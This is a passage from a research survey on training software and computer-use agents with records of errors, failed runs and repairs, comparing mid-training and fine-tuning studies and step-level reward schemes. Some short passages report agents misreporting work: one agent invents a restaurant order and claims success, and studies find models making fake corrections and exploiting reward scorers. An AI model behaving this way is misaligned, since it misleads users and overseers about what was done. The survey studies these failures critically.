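From 2025, several teams applied the idea to mid-training on a much larger scale. They started from public pull requests and added agent runs or other machine-written records. The table gives the number of unique tokens in each team's data.

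| Project | Human development records | Agent runs and other machine-written process |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Dev | 70 billion | 20 billion |
| KAT-Coder | About 20 billion | Amount not given |
| daVinci-Dev | 68.6 billion | 3.1 billion |
| NVIDIA's open recipe | 232.9 billion, plus 104.1 billion of complete code repositories | 39.4 billion |

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to write out a pull request. About 50 billion tokens of the data give only the net change, like a squashed commit. Another 20 billion are "commit packs", which keep the commits in order and pair each message with its change, so they can include work that a later commit removed. But the team kept only merged pull requests, which excludes abandoned ones.

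Kimi-Dev also includes failures that the team scripted. In about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent runs, a model searches a code project for files to change and sometimes picks the wrong ones. The team has the simulated agent open a wrong file and inserts a sentence such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". The run then continues with the real developers' commits. As with the false starts that Ye and colleagues inserted into word problems, the agent recognises the mistake immediately and does not have to work out its cause. The team repeated all its synthetic data four times, bringing the total to about 150 billion tokens.

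*KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng et al., 2025) describes a similar mixture for a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The mid-training data combined pull requests, issues and commits with reasoning written by other models and simulated runs in which an agent changes its plan after feedback. The finished model solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues where a fix must pass the project's tests. But the report includes no comparison with a model trained without the mid-training data, so the score is little evidence of whether process records help.

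*daVinci-Dev* keeps more of each pull request together. Its Python examples give the issue, the full contents of the relevant files, a summary and then the edits in order, as an agent might encounter them. But the team identifies the relevant files from the finished change, so the examples leave out the search for them. A language model rewrites short commit messages such as "fix" into explanations. The data from other popular projects includes comments and reviews in chronological order, so it can contain a reviewer pointing out a fault and the author fixing it.

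In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues describe a recipe for mid-training NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Merged pull requests make up 40.8% of the tokens, whole code repositories 20% and text repeated from pretraining another 20%. They limit agent runs to 10–15% because too much data resembling fine-tuning examples can make later RL less effective.

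Their filters also remove some records of failure. For pull requests linked to an issue, a language model flags problems such as partial fixes and reverts, which undo an earlier change. The team repairs the flagged examples where possible and removes the rest. This improves the match between issue and solution, but reverts are among the few traces of backtracking in a project's history. Raw system and test logs make up 1.2% of the recipe's tokens. Only 632 examples in this part pair a log with a written diagnosis, and the diagnoses do not include repairs.

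### Separating order, quantity and agent runs

The best evidence on what each part contributes comes from *daVinci-Dev* and NVIDIA, because both teams removed parts of their data and fine-tuned the resulting models in the same way. The first table gives *daVinci-Dev*'s scores on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 18,500 successful agent runs:

| Mid-training data | Tokens | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
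|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | 41.9 billion | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| Python pull requests and agent runs | 46.4 billion | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| All pull requests | 68.6 billion | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| All pull requests and agent runs | 73.1 billion | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Mid-training on nearly 42 billion tokens of Python pull requests, written in the order an agent would work, made no difference after this fine-tuning. Using all the pull requests raised scores by one or two points. They helped much more when the fine-tuning data was weaker, raising the larger model's score from 38.0% to 46.4% when it was fine-tuned on about 5,000 runs from a public data set. Mid-training on pull requests may therefore partly make up for a shortage of good agent runs for fine-tuning.

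*daVinci-Dev* also compares its method with Kimi-Dev's. After fine-tuning on the same public runs, Kimi-Dev's mid-trained model scored about 46.0% and *daVinci-Dev*'s scored 46.4%, with fewer than half as many mid-training tokens. *daVinci-Dev* attributes this efficiency to keeping files and edits together. But the two projects selected different pull requests, and more than half of Kimi-Dev's tokens were synthetic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that arrangement.

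Adding agent runs to the pull requests raised the *daVinci-Dev* scores by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Three quarters of the roughly 74,000 runs by the model GLM-4.6 ended with failing tests, and these failed runs supplied 2.4 billion of the 3.1 billion tokens. The team trained on the successful runs three times, but failed runs still made up more than half of the training tokens from this source.

Even so, the improvement can't be credited to the failed runs. The team later used the same successful runs for fine-tuning, so mid-training gave the model extra practice on them. The team did not train on successful and failed runs separately, so the results show only that a mixture with many failed runs can be useful. Without fine-tuning, mid-training on the runs alone produced agents that solved 43.7% and 47.1% of the issues.

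Singhal and colleagues controlled the amount of text more closely. They mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens with and without agent runs. After the same fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, the scores were:

| Mid-training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
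| 100 billion tokens without agent runs | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| 100 billion tokens with agent runs | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The last two rows used the same number of tokens, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. As in *daVinci-Dev*, development records alone added little after strong fine-tuning, but replacing a small part of them with agent runs had a larger effect. Each row comes from a single training run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise, especially on Terminal-Bench.

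Agent runs show how agents respond to failed commands, and the team lists recovery from failure among its reasons for including them. But models also learn from these runs how to call tools and how different harnesses behave. When the team tested the same models in six harnesses, mid-training with agent runs raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.8 points in OpenHands but by 19.0 points in Codex, where the original model had scored lowest. A general improvement in recovery should help in every harness, so the large difference suggests that much of the gain came from familiarity with formats.

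The team didn't report how many runs succeeded. In an early version of the data, the filters removed only about 1% of runs, mostly ones that were unfinished or failed after repetitive loops. The remaining 859,176 runs probably contain many failed commands, but fewer examples of the worst kind of persistence. A team could measure what the failures contribute by training one copy of a model on complete runs and another on the same runs without the failed steps and repairs, adding other successful steps so that both copies train on the same amount of data. None of the four projects reports such a test.

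### Learning from order and from error messages

To test ordered commits separately, Singhal and colleagues also trained two models on 10 billion tokens each. Half of one model's data consisted of code changes, including histories that give a file's first version, its commits in order and its final version. They then asked both models to work out the final versions of other files from those files' histories. The model trained on code changes reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, compared with 1.3% for the other.

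Ordered edits can therefore teach a model to keep track of a file as it changes, which an agent needs to do after undoing something. But the test is almost the same task as the one in the training data, and the team found that scores on this kind of test did not reliably predict how well the model would work as an agent after fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested the effect of masking the environment's replies in agent runs, such as file contents and error messages. In ordinary next-token training, the model learns to predict these replies as well as the agent's actions. With masking, the model still reads the replies but isn't trained to predict them. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified after mid-training with masking and 27.5% without it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning what to do.

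The difference matters for records of failure, because a failed command usually produces an error message and then a response from the agent. Masking trains the model on the response but not on the error message. Kimi-Dev and *daVinci-Dev* both trained on the environment's replies, so they may have lost some of the value of their agent runs. However, NVIDIA tested only one model, and Kimi-Dev's team deliberately included the replies to teach the model how an environment reacts.

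### Changes in how long agents keep going

A few experiments measure persistence as well as the final score. Yang and colleagues took four versions of their model, from before mid-training to after RL, and fine-tuned each on the same 5,016 agent runs. They then varied how many turns the agents could take. The version from before mid-training gained little beyond about 50 turns and the mid-trained version gained little beyond 60, while the post-RL version continued to solve more issues after 70.

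They also compared the agents' first fixes with their final ones. Over three runs on each of 500 issues, the version with no earlier training had 484 correct first fixes and gained 94 more correct solutions by the end. After the full training sequence, it had 605 correct first fixes and gained 113. The later gain rose from about 9% to about 13% of the runs without a correct first fix. This improvement in recovery is modest, and the team notes that it also includes the effect of writing tests between the first and final fixes. The change came from mid-training, fine-tuning on reasoning and RL together.

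NVIDIA's agents became less likely to run until they reached a limit on text or turns. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, 91 of 2,193 runs failed by filling the model's context window, the 256,000 tokens it can take in at once. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training and the same fine-tuning, this fell to 13. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of runs that reached the 200-turn limit fell from 11 to 1 out of 1,500. The agents may have learned to abandon unproductive approaches sooner, but the counts could also have fallen because the agents made fewer errors or read fewer files.

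## Fine-tuning agents on injected errors, failed runs and repairs

Fine-tuning uses far less data than mid-training, so a team can train several copies of a model on different selections of agent runs and compare the results. Most of these comparisons use terminal agents, which make progress mainly by running commands and reading the text that comes back (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, *Terminal Agents*, 2026). Terminals suit this research because many failures produce an error message, and a test program can usually check whether the agent completed the task.

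### Ways to use a failed run

Suppose a strong model, the teacher, attempts 1,000 terminal tasks and 400 of its runs pass the tests. A team that wants to fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on this material has four main options:

- **Keep only the successes.** The student learns from the 400 runs that passed. Many of them still contain failed commands, because the teacher made mistakes and overcame them.
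- **Keep everything.** The student also learns from the 600 runs that failed the tests, including whatever correct work they contain.
- **Inject errors.** A program inserts a wrong step into a correct solution and follows it with a correction. This is cheap, and the team always knows which step is wrong.
- **Repair failures.** A model takes over a failed run partway through and brings it to a successful end. The team has to locate the error and put the machine back into the state it was in at that point.

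Removing failed runs therefore doesn't remove all failures from the data, because successful runs can contain many errors and recoveries. It can also discard many correct steps, which may make up most of a failed run.

All four options can put wrong actions into the training text, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to imitate every action in it. Loss masking, which Singhal and colleagues applied to the environment's replies, can prevent this. Each token gets a weight m, which is 0 if the token belongs to a mistake and 1 otherwise, and training increases

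Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

If the team masks a mistaken command, the student still reads it, and so practises responding to the mistake without practising the mistake itself.

Masking errors requires knowing which steps are wrong, which is easy when the errors were injected but hard in a real run with dozens of steps. Masking may also matter less than one would expect. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on word problems, excluding the false starts from the training objective made almost no difference to accuracy.

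### Injected errors and a model's own errors

Robotics developers often inject errors during training to counter distribution shift. For example, they might move a driving program's camera off centre and teach the program to steer back. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on two small tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4×4 Sudoku grids. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. For each model and task, they fine-tuned one copy on clean solutions and another on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors.

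In one multiplication, the correct step is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The program changes the result to 106,252, as if someone had carried a digit wrongly. It then adds the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and gives the correct step. The team masked the wrong step and trained the model on the added sentence and the correct step.

To make the injected errors realistic, Wu and colleagues first inspected the mistakes of models trained on clean solutions, then programmed similar ones, such as wrong carries and altered digits. To check the similarity in multiplication, they collected 100 natural mistakes from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for the same step. The injected errors included the exact natural mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

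Even so, the injected errors raised accuracy only a little. The gains were under 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, they were about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma did not improve.

To find out why, the team gave the error-trained models solutions that broke off right after an error and checked whether the models used the next step to report a mistake. The injection program had inserted some of the errors, and the copy of the model trained on clean solutions had made others on its own.

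| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognising an error did not guarantee a correction. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of the failed corrections, it repeated the wrong step.

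The largest fall in recognition, from 94% to 8%, was in Sudoku. It is weaker evidence than Gemma's fall in multiplication, because the team measured how well injected errors matched natural ones only in multiplication, and the injected Sudoku errors may have been less realistic. In multiplication, the program had reproduced 99% of Gemma's natural errors, yet recognition still fell from 83% to 20%.

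The natural errors were also not quite on-policy, since they came from a sibling of the model under test. The test gave a model credit only for announcing the problem in the very next step, not for noticing it later.

Wu and colleagues conclude that matching the errors themselves is not enough, because a model's own errors depend on their context. A program can insert a wrong carry anywhere, but a model makes one where its own calculation goes wrong. A model that would have calculated 96,252 can detect an injected 106,252, but if its own calculation gives 106,252, repeating that calculation will not reveal the error. This would explain why Qwen repeated its errors. It explains less about Sudoku, where a model can check a move against the rules without working out the right one.

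Ye and colleagues had better results with inserted false starts, but they included these from the beginning of training, and almost all of the improvement was on problems unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues tested only problems like those in training.

Error injection looks more promising in TermiGen, a 2026 project that injects errors into terminal tasks. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on about 3,300 TermiGen runs, compared with 4.5% for the original model. Injected errors may be more useful in a terminal than in multiplication, because the agent can read the real consequences of a wrong command. But the TermiGen runs also taught the model how to work in a terminal, and the two models used different harnesses. The 14.6-point difference does not show that injection helped,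 because there is no third model trained on similar runs without injected errors.

### Filtering out the failed runs

Many developers fine-tune only on runs that pass the tests. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, tested this practice while building Nemotron-Terminal, a family of terminal agents from NVIDIA. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted a large set of machine-generated tasks. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on three selections of its runs:

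| Runs kept | Number of runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Only those the teacher finished | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

Pi and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful runs show the student realistic errors and how to recover from them. They also point out that filtering removed more than half the data. The unfiltered set was more than three times as large as the success-only set, so the student may just have benefited from more training data.

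The type of task also mattered. A student trained only on the 139,841 runs from tasks built from a list of terminal skills scored 12.4%, the same as one trained on the whole unfiltered set. Training only on the other 124,366 runs, which came from tasks adapted from existing problems, gave a score of 6.2%. A filter that removed more runs from the first group could therefore lower the score even if the student learned nothing from the failures in that group.

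A separate collection contained 226,313 runs, converted from maths, coding and software repair problems. These problems had no tests, so the team could filter the runs only by whether they had finished. Removing the unfinished runs, about 13% of the total, lowered the score from 9.7% to 8.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On the maths problems alone, filtering led to a higher score.

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of failed runs from the effect of size. They generated 5,723 terminal tasks from "agent skills", which are instruction packages that people write to tell agents how to do a particular job. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each task once, and about 2,300 of the runs passed. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on several versions of the data:

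| Training data | Runs | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| A smaller mixture of successes and failures | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All runs, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Keeping only the successes lowered the score by 5.6 points at both sizes. An equally small mixture of successes and failures lowered it by 3.3 points, so more than half of the drop came from having less data. The other 2.3 points are the mixture's advantage over an equal number of successes. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so 2.3 points is a difference of two tasks. Pi and colleagues report margins of error about as large on the same benchmark.

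Even if the difference is real, the failures may not have caused it. A teacher succeeds more often on easy tasks, so a success-only set contains fewer hard ones. Cheng and colleagues mention this explanation and also suggest that failed runs may contain more examples of recovery.

Many of the "failed" runs may have succeeded. The team showed 300 of them to four language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. By majority vote, the models judged that it had in 67.7% of them. If the same share held for all of the roughly 3,400 failed runs, only about 1,100 would be real failures. The models may have been too lenient, since they read transcripts in which agents often claim success. But if they were even partly right, the success filter removed many good solutions that had failed a strict test.

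This may also be why penalising failures did harm. When training lowered the probability of every action in a failed run, the student did slightly worse than when the team left those runs out. Cheng and colleagues explain that most actions in a failed run are correct, so the penalty discourages good steps along with bad ones.

### Errors or careful inspection

An agent that recovers from an error has usually inspected something first, such as a log or a file. A student model may benefit from seeing its teacher inspect things, whether or not there is an error to find. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue this in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, using Terminal-Lego, a collection of terminal tasks they built from Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers.

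The researchers had four models attempt the tasks and selected 8,100 that all four had solved. They then used each model as a teacher, fine-tuning Qwen3 students on its runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest teacher at 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, produced the weakest students, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest at 39.3%, produced the best. DeepSeek's runs averaged 7.3 turns against Claude's 3.8, so students might have learned more from them because they contained more mistakes and recoveries.

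Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each. They trained one set of student models on its shortest successful run for each task and another set on its longest. The longest runs had more turns with errors (3.8 against 2.7), but the students trained on them scored slightly lower, at 5.2% against 6.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12.7% against 13.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

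The team's assumption that the longest runs have a higher density of recoveries is doubtful. The longest runs averaged 12.2 turns and the shortest 8.9, but errors took up a similar share of the turns, about 31% in one set and 30% in the other. The result shows that more of the same mixture does not help. It provides little evidence about the effect of changing the share of errors, and none about runs without errors.

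The second test used only runs from the about 1,700 tasks on which none of the four teachers' runs had produced an error message. DeepSeek was still the best teacher. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 19.1%, compared with 20.6% when trained on all 8,100 runs, while students of the other teachers lost between 4 and 6 points. A student can evidently learn a great deal from runs without visible errors, though some of these runs may contain errors that produced no message, such as a command that wrote a wrong number to a file.

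Yang and colleagues propose that DeepSeek teaches better because it inspects files and folders before changing them. To measure this, they divide the commands in a run into observations, such as listing a folder or printing a file, and actions, such as editing a file or installing a package. The targeted observation ratio (TOR) is

TOR = (actions that follow an observation of the same file or folder) / (all actions).

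For example, an agent that edits four files but has read only one of them beforehand has a ratio of 25%. Looking at an unrelated file does not count. Across the four teachers, a higher ratio mostly went with better students:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | TOR | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
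| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The four teachers can differ in many other ways, so the team also compared runs by the same teacher. They selected two sets of DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks, one with a high ratio (14.3% on average) and one with a low ratio (11.1%). The 32-billion-parameter student scored 14.6% after training on the high-ratio runs and 11.8% after training on the low-ratio runs.

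The team also ran a test with loss masking, which removes turns from the training objective but still lets the student read them. Masking every turn in which DeepSeek only looked at something lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%, but this removed about 40% of the turns from the objective. In a fairer comparison, the team masked fewer turns, and the same number each time. Masking random observations lowered the score to 19.1%, and masking targeted ones lowered it to about 17%.

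The most persuasive result came from changing the teacher's behaviour. The team told Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before writing anything, then had it solve the same 8,100 tasks again. Its ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. The instruction may have changed other things about the runs too. The student of Qwen3.5-Plus, which had almost the same ratio, scored only 17.2%, so the measure misses part of what makes a run useful, such as whether the agent understood the files it looked at.

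If the team is right, the lack of checks in clean training data may matter more than the lack of errors. The New York programmer's commit leaves out both her wrong guess and the step where she printed the times of the missing orders, and a model might benefit more from seeing that step than from seeing the guess.

### What a failed run can teach

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned students on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1%, slightly more than it scored after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 3.5%, barely above the original model's 2.5% and below the 5.6% it reached with Claude's successful runs. The team suggests that only a larger model can learn good habits from a run that ends in failure.

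The runs in this comparison differ in teacher as well as outcome. Claude's runs were poor training data for both students, so their results are easy to match. But in the nearest comparison with a single teacher, DeepSeek's 1,700 error-free successes brought the larger student to 19.1%, three points more than its 2,500 failures did. Those successes and failures came from different tasks, and the failed runs presumably came from harder ones.

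The failed runs had a TOR of 14.1%, about the same as DeepSeek's successes, which fits the idea that inspection is what transfers. For their final models, Yang and colleagues combined 12,800 successful runs with the 2,500 failures. The larger student reached 24.3%, but without a version trained only on the successes, it is unclear whether the failures contributed.

### Training on repairs

None of the terminal studies gave students failures that somebody had gone back and fixed. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, built a data set of such repairs, OS-RecoveryTrain, for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They produced it in five steps:

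1. They joined existing desktop tasks into 477 longer workflows, in which one application's output becomes another's input, and recorded the correct result of every step.
2. Six different agents attempted the workflows. A program compared each failed run with the record and found the step that had caused the failure.
3. The program replayed the failed run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after that error, so that the computer was in the same faulty state.
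4. The model they wanted to train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tried to repair the work with the help of increasingly detailed hints. If up to 24 attempts failed, a stronger model had one try.
5. The team kept the first repair that passed the checks and deleted the hints.

This gave 8,577 repairs, 78.4% of them by Qwen itself. The model is trained to produce only the repair, with the faulty history as context, which has the same effect as masking the errors. Unlike Wu and colleagues' errors, these are mistakes that agents actually made, and the repair may begin many steps after the mistake.

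Hu and colleagues tested the result on different tasks. They took 167 runs that the original Qwen model had failed, and stopped them at various distances after the error, which gave 571 faulty states. The agent then took over without any sign that something was wrong. A recovery counted only if the finished work met every requirement. For comparison, the team fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on clean demonstrations containing the same number of tokens:

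| Training data | Noticed the error | Recovered | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Clean demonstrations | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Repairs | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Repairs, with less checking of the workflows | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| Repairs, with hints left in | 17.0% | 7.4% | 11.1% |

Training on clean demonstrations made the agent better at ordinary tasks but not at recovering from errors. It recovered in 2 of the 571 states, the same number as before training. After training on repairs, it recovered in 59. Many of the states come from the same failed runs, so they are not independent. When only the state immediately after the error is counted, which gives one state per run, the agent trained on repairs recovered in 27 of 167 cases, compared with 2 for the original model.

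Better general ability does not seem to explain the gain. Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent, completed 66.9% of ordinary tasks but recovered from only 12.0% of its own faulty states. The repair-trained Qwen recovered from 14.9% when it took over the same states. In one of them, the user had asked for their usual order from a restaurant. Kimi-K3 opened the restaurant's menu without checking past orders, then made up a meal and reported success. The repair-trained agent took over at the point of the error, opened the order history and found the dish that kept recurring. Yang and colleagues consider this habit of inspecting before acting the most valuable.

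A high recovery rate can be misleading. The version with less checking recovered more often than the main version, but Hu and colleagues found that it did so by redoing earlier work indiscriminately. This helps in a test where every history contains an error. In ordinary tasks, where much of the earlier work is sound, it wastes effort or does damage, and this version's completion rate was 7 points lower. The main version improved on both the recovery test and ordinary tasks, so it had learned more than to redo work indiscriminately.

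The version with the hints left in did worse on every measure than the version without them, because it came to rely on information that is missing in real use. Cheng and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they left the teacher's instructions in their training data.

The agent trained on repairs recovered less often the later it took over after an error. It recovered from 16.2% of its errors when it took over immediately, 9.7% after ten more steps, 5.0% after fifteen, and none after twenty or more. The agent sees only its 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the error is at the edge of what it can see or out of view. The damage has also had more time to spread to other files and applications. Training did not overcome this, even though the data included repairs of errors up to 25 steps old.

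### Which results isolate failure content

Isolating the effect of failures requires two training sets that match in tasks, teacher and amount of text, and differ only in whether they contain failures. Wu and colleagues come closest to this. They trained pairs of models from the same base model, on the same problems and for the same number of steps, but only one model in each pair saw errors. Their mostly negative result is therefore clear, but it applies to very small models trained on injected errors.

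OS-RecoveryTrain is the best evidence from realistic tasks. Hu and colleagues matched the number of tokens, and the effect on recovery was too large to be noise. But the conditions they compared differ in more than the presence of failure. The repairs begin in the middle of a task, a stronger model wrote about a fifth of them, and the rest are the first successes out of up to 24 attempts. The result supports training on verified repairs as a whole, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the errors in the history.

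The terminal studies isolate the effect of errors and failed runs less well. Pi and colleagues' filters changed the amount of data as well as the outcomes of the runs in it. Cheng and colleagues matched the number of runs but not the tasks, and many of the runs they labeled as failures may have succeeded. Yang and colleagues matched the tasks and teacher when they compared long runs with short ones, but the long runs had more of everything, not only errors.

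The two best-controlled studies reached different results, and the origin of the errors is a likely reason. Wu and colleagues' models learned to recognise errors planted by a program, but mostly missed natural ones. Hu and colleagues trained on natural errors, some of them the model's own, and the skill carried over to new tasks.

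## Rewarding steps and learning from the model's own failures

In RL, a model practises on the errors it tends to make, which no corpus can supply in advance. What it learns from them depends on how attempts that go wrong and then recover are rewarded.

### One repaired mistake, scored four ways

Suppose a school has 14 boxes of 8 pencils. It gives 5 pencils to each of 17 pupils and ties the rest into bundles of three. A model works out the number of bundles in five steps:

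1. 14 × 8 = 112 pencils in total.
2. 17 × 5 = 85 pencils handed out.
3. 112 − 85 = 37 pencils left.
4. 85 + 37 is 122, so step 3 is wrong. There are 27 left.
5. 27 ÷ 3 = 9 bundles.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, usually from a model trained to judge steps, called a step scorer or process reward model. The table shows how four schemes would score the solution. The percentages are invented, starting with a 60% chance of success before step 1.

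| Step | Outcome reward | First-error labels | Labels that allow repair | Chance of success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Correct | Correct | 70% | +10 |
| 2 | | Correct | Correct | 80% | +10 |
| 3 | | Wrong | Wrong | 30% | −50 |
| 4 | | Wrong | Correct | 90% | +60 |
| 5 | 1 for the whole solution | Wrong | Correct | 100% | +10 |

With the outcome reward, RL makes all five steps more likely, including the wrong subtraction. Over many attempts this tends to correct itself, because solutions with a wrong subtraction fail more often than those without one.

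First-error labels come from early work on process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled that step and everything after it as incorrect. Step 4 therefore gets the same mark as if the model had carried on with 37 pencils. Training on these marks doesn't reward a model for checking its work after a mistake. It also discourages trying anything uncertain, since all the steps after a bad one are marked incorrect too.

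This did little harm while models rarely corrected themselves. For models that do correct themselves, *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed counting a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

### Early results with process supervision

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Both led to similar error rates in the final answers. When a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions, the error rate was 16.6% after training on final answers and 14.8% after training on human-written solutions.

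The methods differed more in their reasoning. After RL on final answers alone, 12.4% of the solutions with a correct answer still contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the process-based method did better whether both raters had to agree (0.5% against 2.1%) or one was enough (7.1% against 22.8%).

But this measure would count the pencil solution as a failure, because its third step is wrong. It rewards models for making few mistakes and gives them no credit for recovering.

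In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a set of much harder problems. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample. They also released the 800,000 human judgements of individual steps used to train it.

### Scoring progress

Human labels at that scale are expensive. A cheaper method has a model complete the solution several times from each step and counts how often it succeeds, which gives the chance-of-success column in the table. According to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, such automatic scores had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success instead:

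progress of a step = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step),

where Q is the chance that a separate model, the prover, would finish the solution correctly. A score based on the level alone favours a bad step from a promising position over a good step from a poor one. Setlur and colleagues also point out that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

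In the pencil example, the repair earns the largest reward of any step. The model still can't earn extra reward by making mistakes to fix them, because the loss of 50 and the gain of 60 add up to the same +10 as going straight from 80% to 90%.

The prover has to differ from the model in training. If they are the same model, the RL update is identical to the one from outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover would correct the wrong subtraction every time, so its chance of success would stay near 100% and step 3 would receive no penalty. A very weak one would fail whichever step it started from. The most useful provers are between these extremes, and some are weaker than the model they help to train.

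Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters were over 6% more accurate after RL with progress rewards than after RL with a trained outcome scorer, and they needed one-sixth to one-fifth as many samples.

### Step scorers for self-correction and for agents

Yang and colleagues tested three publicly available step scorers on solutions with correct final answers. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the solution later corrected. The table shows how often each scorer accepted the solutions as correct:

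| Step scorer | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

MathShepherd rejected almost three quarters of the solutions in which a model had made a mistake and fixed it. If developers used MathShepherd as a reward, RL would discourage models from fixing their mistakes, which agents need to do.

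The team then had a reasoning model label 1.7 million samples according to the two new rules, and trained a scorer on them. When each scorer picked the best of 64 answers to each MATH problem, the new scorer's choice was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best scorer. Better labels in general may explain part of the improvement, since the scorers differ in more than how they treat repairs.

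*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes another solution, which is to judge only the reasoning that remains after the model retracts something. Once step 4 has replaced 37 with 27, the remaining derivation has no error.

Scoring steps is harder for agents, because an action is often neither right nor wrong in itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that scorers for agents therefore have to estimate an action's value from what eventually happens. In the New York debugging session, adding an index was a reasonable idea, and its failure led the programmer to ask the question that solved her problem. For each action, *AgentPRM* (2025) combines an estimate of the chance of success after it, called promise, with an estimate of the dependence between successive steps, called progress.

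Any learned scorer also has flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against the scorer can learn to exploit them. If the scorer rewards recovery, one easy exploit would be to announce a correction without making one. Models already do something like this. *FoE* (2026) found that in Qwen3-8B's first solution to a problem, 67.1% of its responses to errors in its reasoning were real corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In its later solutions to the same problem, fake corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered real corrections. A scorer that rewarded visible signs of correction would reward fake corrections as well as real ones.

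### SCoRe: practising on one's own first answers

Even when a model makes its own mistakes in training, it may not learn to correct them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems, told it that there might be an error, and asked it to answer again. Nothing indicated whether the first answer was right. They also tried several kinds of fine-tuning:

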